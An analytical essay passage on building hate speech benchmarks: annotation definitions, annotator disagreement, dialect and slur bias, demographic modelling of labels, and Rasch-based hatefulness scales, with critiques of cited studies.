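Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, lists five criteria for defining hate speech, taken from earlier work by Khurana and colleagues: which groups the definition covers, their social status, who is speaking, what kind of negative remark counts, and what consequences the remark might have. For the kettle post, a written rule would have to specify whether refugees are a covered group and whether sarcasm is enough to count.

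Röttger and colleagues don't report how many tweets each group called hateful, but their agreement figures allow a partial estimate, because kappa depends on how common each answer is. The rarer answer made up about 20% of labels in the descriptive and control groups and about 17% in the prescriptive group, though the formula doesn't show which answer was rarer. So the prescriptive group didn't agree just by giving almost every tweet the same answer. Two people who each gave the rarer answer to a random 17% of tweets would still disagree about 29% of the time.

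The experiment probably overstates the effect for ordinary tweets, because Röttger and colleagues chose disputed ones. The prescriptive group's prompt, unlike the control group's, also asked for objective judgments, which may explain a little of the gap. The experiment measured only agreement, not whether people applied the criteria correctly.

### Labels that are neither rule nor survey

Röttger and colleagues also graded 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse by how their builders had instructed annotators. Four leaned towards the descriptive approach, five leaned towards the prescriptive, and two fitted neither. One of those two was the Davidson dataset, whose coders had a short definition and an explanatory paragraph but still had to judge whether a writer intended to humiliate someone. These instructions are quite close to those in the control condition.

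A majority label from such a dataset is hard to interpret. The rule left the decision to the coders, so the label records the majority opinion of three people, which is too few for a survey. The label is still published as "hate speech", and a company that trains a moderation model on it will be enforcing those coders' opinions as if they were a policy.

The other dataset that fitted neither approach is a 2016 collection of tweets by Zeerak Talat and Dirk Hovy. It has a list of eleven tests for hate speech, including whether a tweet uses a racial slur, supports a "problematic" hashtag, or criticises a minority without a well-founded argument. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, praise this list as explicit and precise, and recommend it over vaguer definitions like Davidson's. Röttger and colleagues object that several of the tests invite subjective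 answers. They seem to be right, and a long definition can therefore leave as much to opinion as a short one. For example, two people who disagree about immigration will probably also disagree about which arguments against it are well founded.

### What "toxic", "hateful" and "offensive" cover

Fortuna and colleagues compared six English datasets and found that their builders had defined equivalent concepts differently. The table below applies some of these definitions to two invented posts. HatEval contains tweets about immigrants and women, and TRAC contains Facebook posts sorted by how aggressive they are. The Wikipedia comments come from a public competition to detect toxic comments. Fortuna and colleagues found no definitions for that dataset and assumed that its builders had used those of the Perspective API, which the same team developed. The table also includes a dataset that Fortuna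 and colleagues did not study, the 100,000 tweets described in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*.

| Dataset | "Immigrants are lazy." | The kettle post |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hate speech | Hate speech if the coder infers an intent to humiliate |
| HatEval | Hate speech (linking origin with laziness is on its list) | Hate speech if "another boatload" disparages immigrants |
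| TRAC | Overt aggression | Covert aggression, which includes insincere politeness |
| 100,000 tweets | Offensive, the label for insults to a group | Offensive or normal |
| Wikipedia comments | Toxic, probably also identity hate | Probably no label |

The first post is an ordinary insult to a group, with no sarcasm, yet it counts as hate speech in some datasets and not in others. A model trained on the 100,000 tweets could learn its task perfectly and still get this post wrong on HatEval.

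Dataset builders don't always follow their own categories either. In the Wikipedia dataset, obscenity and insults are supposed to be kinds of toxicity, but Fortuna and colleagues found 317 comments labelled "obscene" and 301 labelled "insult" that were not labelled "toxic".

They also compared the texts themselves by converting each message to a list of numbers based on its words, averaging the numbers within each category, and measuring how far apart the averages were. Davidson's hate speech was close to HatEval's hate speech and to Wikipedia's "identity hate", but further from the racist and sexist tweets in the Talat and Hovy dataset. Those sexist tweets were closer to Wikipedia's "toxic" comments than to the "misogynous" tweets in another dataset. "Toxicity" and "aggression", both general terms for abusive behaviour, were not close. But the averages also reflect topic and platform, so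 datasets built with the same definition and different search terms could look far apart.

Fortuna and colleagues then ran the Perspective API's toxicity classifier on the messages in each category, mixed with harmless messages from the same dataset. The classifier did best on the categories for toxic or offensive messages, and worse on those for racism and threats. Its F1 score for hate speech was higher on Davidson's tweets than on HatEval's, and lowest on the Wikipedia comments, even though its training data included comments from Wikipedia. Fortuna and colleagues think this confirms that each dataset has its own version of hate speech.

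The scores alone don't establish that, because F1 also depends on how common hate speech is in the test. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful messages and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If a quarter of the messages are hateful, its F1 score is 0.76. If only 1% are hateful, the same classifier scores 0.14 under the same definition. Roughly a quarter of the messages in the test on Davidson's tweets were hateful. About 90% of the Wikipedia comments are harmless, and hate speech is one of the smaller categories among the rest. Fortuna and colleagues acknowledge that these proportions affect the results, so the ranking probably reflects both the mix of messages and the definitions.

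*THOS* (2023) gives more direct evidence that language can be hateful without being offensive. It labelled tweets separately for hate speech and for offensive language, and about 55% of the hate speech contained no offensive language. A classifier that detected only offensive language would miss all of those tweets.

### Nine questions in place of one label

When a single label combines several judgments, one remedy is to ask about each of them separately. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, propose a way to test such questions before committing to a gold label. They tried it on 4,699 sentences from 65 commercial documents, mostly in French, and not on hate speech. The task was to identify what reason, if any, a sentence gave a customer to buy.

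Procurement experts had defined three kinds of reason: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, and obligation and safety. Each sentence was supposed to have one of these labels or none. The experts then divided each category into three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sentence mentions a financial gain. Five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, answered all nine questions about every sentence.

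Rair and colleagues looked for two causes of disagreement. The first is an unclear question. Among sentences where at least one of the five models answered yes to a question, they counted how often the models split three to two. For the question about mandatory requirements, the models split this way 38.2% of the time and all said yes only 20.1% of the time. For the question about perceived quality, they split this way 23.3% of the time and all said yes 44.9% of the time. Rair and colleagues suggest that "mandatory" could mean required by law, by contract or in practice, and a clearer definition could fix that.

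The other cause is overlap between categories, which clearer definitions may not fix. Of the 1,951 sentences that gave a reason to buy, 44.6% fell into two or three categories. One example is "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive", which covers both performance and user experience. Two annotators can agree about everything in that sentence and still choose different labels, as with hateful and offensive tweets on the Davidson form. Builders then need either a rule about which category takes priority or a form that lets annotators choose both.

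The 44.6% comes from a lenient rule that counted a category as present if any of five models answered yes to any of its three questions. Rair and colleagues report that the main overlaps persisted under stricter thresholds, but the overall share would probably be lower.

They also had five experts assign a single category to each of 389 sentences. Agreement was low, with a kappa of about 0.28. The experts split most often between performance and user experience, which was also the pair that the models most often found together. This match is encouraging, but there were only three possible pairs, so it had a one-in-three chance of happening by luck. The experts never answered the nine questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the questions that were unclear to the models would also be unclear to people.

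Separate questions could well help with hate speech too, and one research team has built a hate speech scale from ten of them. But a benchmark builder can make questions easier to agree on by making them too narrow. The procurement experts decided to count only what a sentence states outright, because otherwise each of them inferred something different. Under that rule, the kettle post would get a "no" to any question about contempt, since it only implies it. Agreement would rise, but the benchmark would lose content validity because it would leave out implied hatred.

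People may also answer differently when asked about the parts of a rule than when asked about the whole rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some people whether items had certain features and others whether the items broke a rule banning those features. The study covered dress codes, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments, with 2,000 items per setting and 20 people per item in each condition. In all four settings, the answers about features implied more violations than people found when they judged the rule directly. Models trained on the answers about features also found more violations than those people did.

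The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, but less than 8 points for comments. Only 3.5% of individual comments had significantly different answers in the two conditions, and chance alone could produce up to 5% at the threshold Balagopalan and colleagues used. So the problem may be modest for text, though a single invented comment policy is too little evidence to be sure.

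### What each side assumes

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) examines what researchers assume when annotators disagree. In the older practice, researchers treat annotators as imperfect instruments for finding one true label. Perspectivist researchers treat the differences between annotators as information to preserve.

Fleisig and colleagues think the older practice confuses two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but isn't necessarily prejudiced or incompetent. A refugee might recognise a hostile phrase in the kettle post that other annotators miss, and the average would then be the less informed answer. Even if the goal is to measure average public opinion, a majority vote won't do so reliably, because crowd workers are not typical of the public, few of them see each text,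 and a handful of them may supply many of the labels.

Perspectivists often assume that demographics explain disagreement between annotators, although Fleisig and colleagues cite research on hate speech in which gender and education predicted disagreement poorly. Perspectivists also tend not to specify which disagreements are acceptable. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, an annotator might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". The limits are harder to set for hate speech. If an annotator sees nothing hateful in a call to kill refugees, the dataset's builder applies a rule whether they keep that answer as an opinion or discard it.

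Fleisig and colleagues point out that many labelling tasks combine rules and opinions, and they ask dataset builders to state the rules so that others can challenge them. This suggests that Röttger and colleagues are too strict in asking builders to pick one approach. A builder could sensibly label explicit threats by a written rule and collect opinions about sarcasm, as long as users of the dataset can tell which labels came from rules and which from opinions.

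The case for written rules is still strong where a policy exists. A benchmark of posts that break a particular platform's policy can have good construct validity, even if most people dislike the policy. If its annotators disagree, either someone misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap, and the builders can investigate. The rule still reflects the opinions of whoever wrote it, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this may leave out marginalised people. But outsiders can at least read the rule and object to it, which they can't do with the unstated views of three coders.

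But even a good definition of hate speech doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the dataset will detect everything the definition covers. *DefVerify* (2024) tested models trained on six hate speech datasets against each dataset's own definition. For most of the datasets, the models failed to recognise some aspects of hate speech that the definition explicitly mentioned. These failures could come from the labels, the choice of texts or the models, so they don't prove that annotators ignored the definitions.

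With descriptive labels, a careless answer can look like an unusual opinion, and removing the people who disagree with the majority would discard opinions the labels are meant to record. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checks that don't penalise minority views, such as asking the same person about the same text twice. The procurement experts in Rair and colleagues' experiment repeated their own answer between about 71% and 90% of the time, so some of their disagreement with one another was probably due to inconsistency.

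Someone who clicks "not hateful" on everything would pass that check. Builders can catch such people by including a few texts with an obvious answer, a method Fleisig and colleagues also mention. They must decide in advance that no reasonable person could disagree about those texts, so even a survey of opinions needs a few prescriptive labels.

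## Slurs, dialect and who is asked to judge them

Some words are insults from one speaker and greetings from another. Many Black Americans use a form of the n-word among friends, and some gay people and women use words that others have long used against them. Researchers call these reclaimed slurs. Annotators usually see only the text, so they have to guess who wrote it.

Dialect causes a similar problem. African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects common among, but not limited to, Black Americans, and some of its ordinary phrases sound rude to outsiders. "His ass", for example, can mean "him". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested such phrases on the Perspective API, which gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%.

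### Dialect and the "offensive" label

Sap and colleagues looked for the source of this bias in the Davidson dataset and a 2018 collection by Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues. For the 2018 collection, crowd workers had sorted about 100,000 tweets into hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Tweets don't state their dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it from the words, using an existing program trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, together with census data on race.

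In the Davidson dataset, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", −0.41 with "neither" and close to zero (−0.06) with "hate speech". In the Founta dataset, the correlation was 0.36 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful". The correlation with "hateful" came mostly from one word, since it fell to 0.05 when Sap and colleagues left out tweets with the reclaimed form of the n-word.

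These correlations don't prove that annotators misjudged the tweets. Davidson and colleagues collected tweets by searching for terms on the Hatebase list, which also contains words with harmless meanings, such as "bird" and "yankees". If AAE tweets mostly got into the dataset through swearwords and slurs, and other tweets through words like "yankees", dialect would correlate with the label even if every annotator were fair. Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing each word in turn and found that almost all the correlations held. This rules out any single word as the cause, but the search list as a whole could still be responsible.

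They then trained a classifier on each dataset and checked its mistakes separately for AAE and for what they call White-aligned English.

| Training labels | Dialect of test tweets | Accuracy | Share of tweets without the label "offensive" (Davidson) or "abusive" (Founta) that the classifier wrongly gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| Davidson | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% |
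| Founta | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Founta | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% |

The Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE than on White-aligned English, even though it flagged nearly half of the AAE tweets that annotators had not found offensive. Both can be true only if few AAE tweets lacked the "offensive" label. With a total error rate of 5.7%, at most about one in eight did. A classifier that called every AAE tweet offensive would have scored well on this benchmark, and a team that checked only accuracy would have concluded that its classifier worked especially well on AAE.

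On ordinary tweets, not collected by searching for slurs, the same classifier gave tweets in AAE an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for tweets in White-aligned English. Sap and colleagues also ran it on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, so this comparison doesn't depend on the dialect program. The averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. Calling these gaps bias assumes that tweets in one dialect are no more toxic on average than tweets in the other. Sap and colleagues state this assumption but don't test it.

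Other language software shares this problem with toxicity classifiers. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) cites research showing that widely used programs for identifying languages are more likely to mistake AAE for something other than English.

### Telling annotators who probably wrote the tweet

If annotators call AAE offensive because they don't recognise the dialect, telling them about it should change their answers. Sap and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet with its author's likely race. Five workers in each group judged each tweet, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

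| What workers saw | Offensive to you | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Information about race lowered both shares by about a third or slightly less. Information about dialect clearly lowered only the second share, because the first share's drop from 26.9% to 23.2% could be chance.

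The instructions for both groups also told workers that certain words, including the reclaimed n-word and the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Some workers may have read the tweet differently once they knew who had probably written it, and others may have just applied that rule. Sap and colleagues mention that workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Each group had only 81 to 143 workers, about three-quarters of them white, so differences between the groups may also explain a little of the effect.

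The experiment is therefore better evidence that the labels depend on information missing from the text than that annotators failed to notice the dialect. The wording of the question mattered just as much. Workers who saw only the tweet were far more likely to say it could offend someone than to say it offended them. When the question is only "Is this offensive?", each annotator has to decide which of those two questions to answer.

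### What annotators believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied the people who judge a text rather than the person who wrote it. In their first study, 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts, such as "Where is white history month?", were hostile to Black people but contained no swearing. Another five were harmless posts in African American English (AAE), and the last five contained swearwords that didn't refer to any group. The participants then answered questionnaires about their beliefs.

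Participants who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). So did people who thought offensive speech should not be restricted (−0.47) and conservatives (−0.44). People who believed that hate speech harms its targets rated the posts as more racist (0.53).

The participants' own race mattered much less. Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5 and white participants gave them 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. There was no significant difference in how racist they found the posts. In a rough comparison using squared correlations, racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in the offensiveness ratings and race for about 1%. Black participants made up 13% of the sample, but even if they had made up half, race would account for only about 2%.

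The comparison slightly overstates the role of beliefs, because the scale of racist beliefs and the rating partly measure the same attitude. The scale measures resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists, and someone who agrees with the resentment in "I don't get government benefits just for being white" is unlikely to call the post racist. This is worrying for benchmark builders because a gold label for such a post may reflect the politics of the people who happened to judge it.

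The results were much weaker for the AAE posts. Racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with calling these posts racist, and nothing predicted how offensive people found them. White and Black participants didn't differ significantly in their offensiveness ratings (0.14 standard deviations), which Sap and colleagues had not expected. But these five posts contained no swearwords, unlike many of the AAE tweets in the earlier datasets.

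The second study was closer to ordinary benchmark building. It had 571 posts and 173 annotators, and six people judged each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. The AAE posts could now include swearwords and slurs. Conservatives rated these posts as more racist (a coefficient of 0.21 in a model that allows for differences between individual annotators), and for posts with the reclaimed n-word the coefficient was 0.47. Race again made no significant difference. White annotators' failure to understand AAE is therefore too simple an explanation for the labels, and replacing white annotators with Black annotators might change the labels less than choosing people with different politics.

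### Disagreement inside a community

A natural way to judge reclaimed slurs is to ask the people the words were meant to hurt. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested whether such people agree in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They took 100 posts for each of three words: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and "bitch". They recruited Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators through three organisations for AI researchers. Annotators said whether each use was derogatory, and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech. They answered the second question twice, first supposing that the post's author belonged to the community and then that the author didn't.

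| | N-word | Anti-gay slur | "Bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Krippendorff's alpha: is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Alpha: report it if an insider wrote it? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Alpha: report it if an outsider wrote it? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| "Report" answers, insider author | 24% | 29% | 41% |
| "Report" answers, outsider author | 54% | 56% | 56% |

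In the last two rows, the same people judged the same words. Changing only the supposed author more than doubled the share of "report" answers for the n-word and almost doubled it for the anti-gay slur. Asking the two questions together may have encouraged people to give different answers, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Benchmark builders who give one of these posts a single gold label are therefore assuming an author, possibly without realising it.

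Agreement was low on every question. When annotators imagined an outsider using the n-word, two of them would disagree about 53% of the time, slightly more often than if they had answered by coin toss. This could happen if some annotators think no outsider should ever use the word, while others judge each post by its content.

Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators and found that some of their answers reflected differences in experience. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the anti-gay slur because it seemed to belong to gay men who are not trans. For this person, "LGBTQIA+" was too broad to use for deciding who counts as an insider.

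Other disagreements had more ordinary causes. One person connected a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" with Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Some posts used "bitch" for an actual dog, or the anti-gay slur in its British sense of a cigarette. The annotators had no training, and English was not everyone's first language. The low alphas therefore reflect missing context and misreading as well as sincere differences of opinion.

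The study also had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show whether insiders agree with one another more or less than other people do. And 21 people from AI research networks are not a representative sample of three communities, as Chance and colleagues say. But even a small sample can show that a shared identity doesn't guarantee agreement. If a benchmark kept one label from Black annotators and another from white annotators, it would still hide the disagreement among the six people who judged the n-word posts.

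High agreement within a group would not show that its labels are correct either. Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of three annotators who agree perfectly that cats are better than dogs.

#### How a moderation system compared

Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' judgments with the "identity attack" score from one moderation system, the Perspective API. For each post, they took the difference between this score and the share of annotators who would report the post. The difference averaged 0.42 for the n-word with an insider author and 0.14 with an outsider. For the anti-gay slur it was about 0.30 with either author, and for "bitch" it was 0.18 with an insider and 0.22 with an outsider.

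They conclude that Perspective treats posts with the n-word as if outsiders had written them. The numbers fit that conclusion, which means Black users who use the word among themselves are likely to have harmless posts flagged. But the gap of 0.14 doesn't show that Perspective can tell which posts an outsider should not have written. It never scored a post with the n-word below 0.40, and the annotators would report 54% of these posts on average if outsiders had written them. With six annotators who agree no better than chance, a program that scored every post 0.54 would have a gap of about 0.15.

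### Arabic dialects and a builder's recollection

Arabic has many dialects, and a word that is harmless in one can be offensive in another. *Hate speech detection with ADHAR* (Charfi, Besghaier and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of 4,240 tweets in Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi dialects and in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Each tweet is labelled "hate" or "not hate" and belongs to one of four categories: nationality, religion, ethnicity or race. Two annotators judged each tweet.

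The builders aimed for at least 100 hateful and 100 non-hateful tweets for every combination of dialect and category. As a result, a tweet's dialect is almost no help in predicting whether it is hateful, which avoids the correlation that Sap and colleagues found in the Davidson dataset.

Balancing a dataset doesn't remove every shortcut. Charfi and colleagues found tweets by searching for insults typical of each dialect, so a model could learn to look for those insults. Their best model, a version of BERT for Arabic, distinguished hateful tweets from others with 94% accuracy. That score could mean that the model recognizes Arabic hate speech well, or that the test consists largely of obvious cases.

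Zaghouani, who helped build ADHAR, remembers the labelling as much less clear-cut, with Arabic speakers often sincerely disagreeing about what was offensive. This recollection, described earlier, covers both ADHAR and the dataset from *So Hateful! Building a Multi-Label Hate Speech Annotated Arabic Dataset* (Zaghouani, Mubarak and Biswas, 2024).

The size and balance of ADHAR and its model scores are measurements, but the claim that disagreement followed country, education and politics is only a recollection. It's plausible, and someone who built the dataset and read the disputed tweets may have seen things that an agreement statistic would miss. But two labels per tweet are a poor basis for checking the claim, because they can show that two people disagreed but not whether the disagreement came from their countries, their politics or a labeling mistake. If Charfi and colleagues gave each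 tweet to speakers of its own dialect, people from distant countries would rarely have judged the same tweet.

### Whose answers the majority vote leaves out

When many annotators have labelled many texts, researchers can check whom the majority vote represents. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, did this for hate speech, sentiment and six emotions by using Cohen's kappa to compare each annotator's labels with the majority labels for the same texts.

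For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, as did more than 450 of 1,481 annotators for sentiment. The published labels therefore poorly reflect the judgments of about a third of the annotators. Some of them may have been careless, and kappa tends to be low for rare labels, which may affect the figure for "disgust".

However, the method overstates agreement, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. Suppose two annotators agree on 70% of texts and a third answers by tossing a coin. The third will still match the majority 65% of the time, because their vote decides the result whenever the other two split.

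Prabhakaran and colleagues then checked whether some groups of annotators agreed less with the majority label than others did. They could do this only for the sentiment dataset, which included annotators' demographics. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators. Differences by gender and politics were not significant.

The racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). Its statistical significance is also uncertain, because the reported test implies about 2,390 observations, while the dataset has 1,481 annotators. The evidence that majority voting leaves out many individuals is much stronger than the evidence that it leaves out a particular race. Neither number for race concerns hate speech.

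### Predicting a person's answer from their group

The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much an annotator's group helps to predict that person's labels. It used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States, about 22 each.

Their basic model had a part that processed the comment and a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's answers. In a second version they added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women. In a third they kept the group layers but assigned people to groups at random. If knowing the group helps, the second version should beat the other two.

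The three versions had nearly the same F1 scores, with 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 on labels from women and 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 on labels from men. Results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar, with no significant differences.

The test made it hard for demographics to improve predictions, because the model had already seen each person's own answers. Group membership might be more useful for predicting the labels of someone who has not labelled anything yet. Orlikowski and colleagues tested one attribute at a time, left out race and politics, and used comments on many subjects. They expect group membership to matter more for comments that attack the annotators' own groups, and cite research in which LGBTQ annotators found homophobic content more toxic than others did.

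Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave their model a combination of attributes, including race, politics, education and age, and tested it on a hate speech dataset and on the toxicity dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues used. Its F1 score for predicting individual hate speech labels was 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a model given only the text. They argue that the earlier design failed because about 20 labels per person are too few to train a separate layer.

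That criticism is reasonable, but the gain of 0.31 is not good evidence that demographic information improves predictions. The text-only model learned from majority labels but had to predict individual ones, which put it at a disadvantage. The gain also almost vanished when Zhang and Çöltekin changed the component that turns text into numbers. With two other common versions of that component, the text-only model scored 0.698 and 0.702 on hate speech, and the demographic model scored 0.708 and 0.710. For toxicity, demographics still added about 0.03 to 0.04.

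Even that smaller gain may not come from groups. Three genders, six age groups and eight levels of education already make 144 combinations, and the model also received politics, race and other attributes. Many of the 2,316 annotators in the hate speech data probably had a combination that nobody else had. At most one of them was missing from the training data, because Zhang and Çöltekin split the texts between training and test but not the people. The model could therefore have used the attributes to identify individual annotators and learned how each one answers. A fairer test would have the model predict the labels of people who were not in the training data.

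*Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that training large language models with annotators' gender, age, race and education didn't significantly improve predictions of their answers. Training on the annotators' own earlier labels improved predictions by a relatively large margin.

Whom a builder recruits still matters. Suppose half of white annotators would call a borderline post offensive, and Black annotators differ from them by 0.30 standard deviations, as they did for the anti-Black posts. About 62% of Black annotators would then call it offensive. Knowing an annotator's race would hardly help predict that person's answer, but a majority of three white annotators would label the post offensive 50% of the time, compared with 68% for three Black annotators.

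## Hate speech measured on a scale built from ten questions

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) try to measure hatefulness on a continuous scale, like temperature. They compare the usual yes-or-no label to a weather forecast that offers only "hot" or "cold".

They wrote down what the scale should contain before collecting any labels, a step that Wallach and colleagues say researchers often skip. The scale has eight levels, with support for genocide at the top, followed by violence, dehumanization (such as comparing a group to insects), hostility and bias. Neutral speech is at zero. Counterspeech, which answers hate speech, and speech that supports a group are below zero.

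For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 11,143 people in the United States labelled 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) explain that the builders used two classifiers to estimate how hateful each comment was, then deliberately chose many of those that scored highest.

Annotators first marked which groups a comment was about, such as a religion or nationality. They answered the ten questions only if they had marked at least one group. Most questions had five possible answers. The table gives Kennedy and colleagues' estimate of each question's difficulty, meaning how hateful a comment has to be before people choose the answers that indicate more hate.

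| What the question covers | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | −2.62 |
| Disrespect for the group | −2.26 |
| Attacking or defending the group | −1.10 |
| Insult | −0.94 |
| Presenting the group as inferior | −0.51 |
| Dehumanization | 0.61 |
| Humiliation | 0.63 |
| Hate speech, yes or no | 0.86 |
| Call for violence | 2.22 |
| Call for mass killing | 3.11 |

Kennedy and colleagues count this order as evidence of construct validity because they had predicted it. It's fairly weak evidence, since almost any theory of hate speech would put mass killing above rudeness. A harder test used a reference set of comments that the researchers had picked to illustrate the levels. The average score rose from level to level, but it barely separated hostility from dehumanization or violence from genocide. Kennedy and colleagues suggest merging each pair.

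### Separating the comment from the annotator

To turn the answers into one score, they used item response theory, a family of statistical models that is common in educational testing. In an exam, a student's chance of answering correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. The version that Kennedy and colleagues used, a Rasch model, also has a term for each annotator. With yes-or-no answers, it would be:

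log-odds of "yes" = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − strictness of the annotator

The odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and positive values mean "yes" is more likely. A strict annotator is someone who needs a lot of convincing that a comment is hateful, so higher strictness means fewer "yes" answers. (The papers call this "severity", which is easy to read the wrong way round.)

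Suppose three annotators judge a comment with a hatefulness of 1 on a question with a difficulty of 0.

| Annotator's strictness | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 − 0 − (−1) = 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 − 0 − 2 = −1 | 0.27 |

These three people would disagree about the label 84% of the time, even though the comment's hatefulness in the model is 1 for all of them. A majority of three annotators like the first would label the comment hateful 96% of the time, compared with 18% for three annotators like the last.

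The model can estimate strictness because the comment's effect cancels out when you compare two people's answers to the same question about it. The first two annotators in the table differ in strictness by 2, so the first has about 7.4 times the odds of saying "yes" (e² ≈ 7.4). In the model, this ratio is the same for every comment and question. If one annotator keeps saying "no" where others say "yes", the model attributes this to the annotator, not the comments.

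This works only if annotators rate some of the same comments. Kennedy and colleagues gave each person 26 comments, six of them from the reference set, and aimed for four annotators on each of the other comments. This linked all the annotators into one network, so the model could compare people who had no comments in common.

#### Answers with more than two options

Most of the questions had graded answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for example. The model treats these as a series of steps. If p(k) is the probability of answer k, then:

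log[p(k) / p(k−1)] = hatefulness − difficulty − strictness − threshold(k)

The threshold is the extra difficulty of moving up from one answer to the next, and each question has its own set of thresholds. For example, a question might have the answers "no", "unsure" and "yes", with thresholds of −1 and 1. For the second annotator above, whose first three terms add up to 0, "unsure" is then 2.7 times as likely as each of the other answers, which gives probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21%.

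Annotators didn't use the five answer options consistently, so the scale's builders merged some of them. In the version that Sachdeva and colleagues describe, only the questions on sentiment and respect kept all five. Those on status, dehumanization, violence and genocide were reduced to two. Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.5 for every question before the merging and rose for all of them afterward. Some of the scale's fine detail was therefore never in the data. For example, four annotators who answer "strongly agree" to the genocide question count the same as four who answer "agree".

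### The score compared with a yes-or-no label

Kennedy and colleagues compared the score with how much annotators agreed that a comment was hate speech. The correlation was 0.60, so agreement on the yes-or-no question explained 36% of the variation in the score. They conclude that the score contains about three times as much information as agreement on that question.

That conclusion holds only if all the variation in the score reflects hatefulness. But the scale also covers supportive speech. Annotators asked whether a comment is hate speech should answer "no" for both supportive and neutral comments, so their answers can't distinguish the two. With only about four annotators per comment, the share of "yes" answers is also a crude measure. The 36% shows that the two measures differ, but not that the score measures hate speech better.

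The scores can separate comments that share a label, but someone still has to decide where hate speech begins. In Hugging Face's *hatespeech 3-class column*, a discussion on the website that hosts the public dataset, a user asked why "white people are trash" and "that kenyan girl is gorgeous" both had the label "no". One of the builders replied that the scores were far apart, at 0.46 and −4.28, and that 0.46 was in the region of mild hate speech. But Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* puts the approximate cut-off for hate speech at 0.5 and describes scores from −1 to 0.5 as neutral or ambiguous, which contradicts the builder's reply.

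A comparison with Google's Perspective API raises a question about the scale's discriminant validity. The hate speech score correlated at 0.66 with Perspective's general toxicity score, but at only 0.42 with its score for attacks on identity, which sounds much closer to hate speech. Perspective's identity score may be poor, but the scale may also partly measure how nasty a comment is, because several of the ten questions are about insults, disrespect and negative sentiment.

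The model's estimate of the scores' reliability was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. This is probably too high, because one person's ten answers about a comment aren't ten independent observations. An annotator who misses a joke will get most of the ten wrong. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that a model that accounted for this dependence would give a more accurate estimate.

### Removing annotators who don't fit

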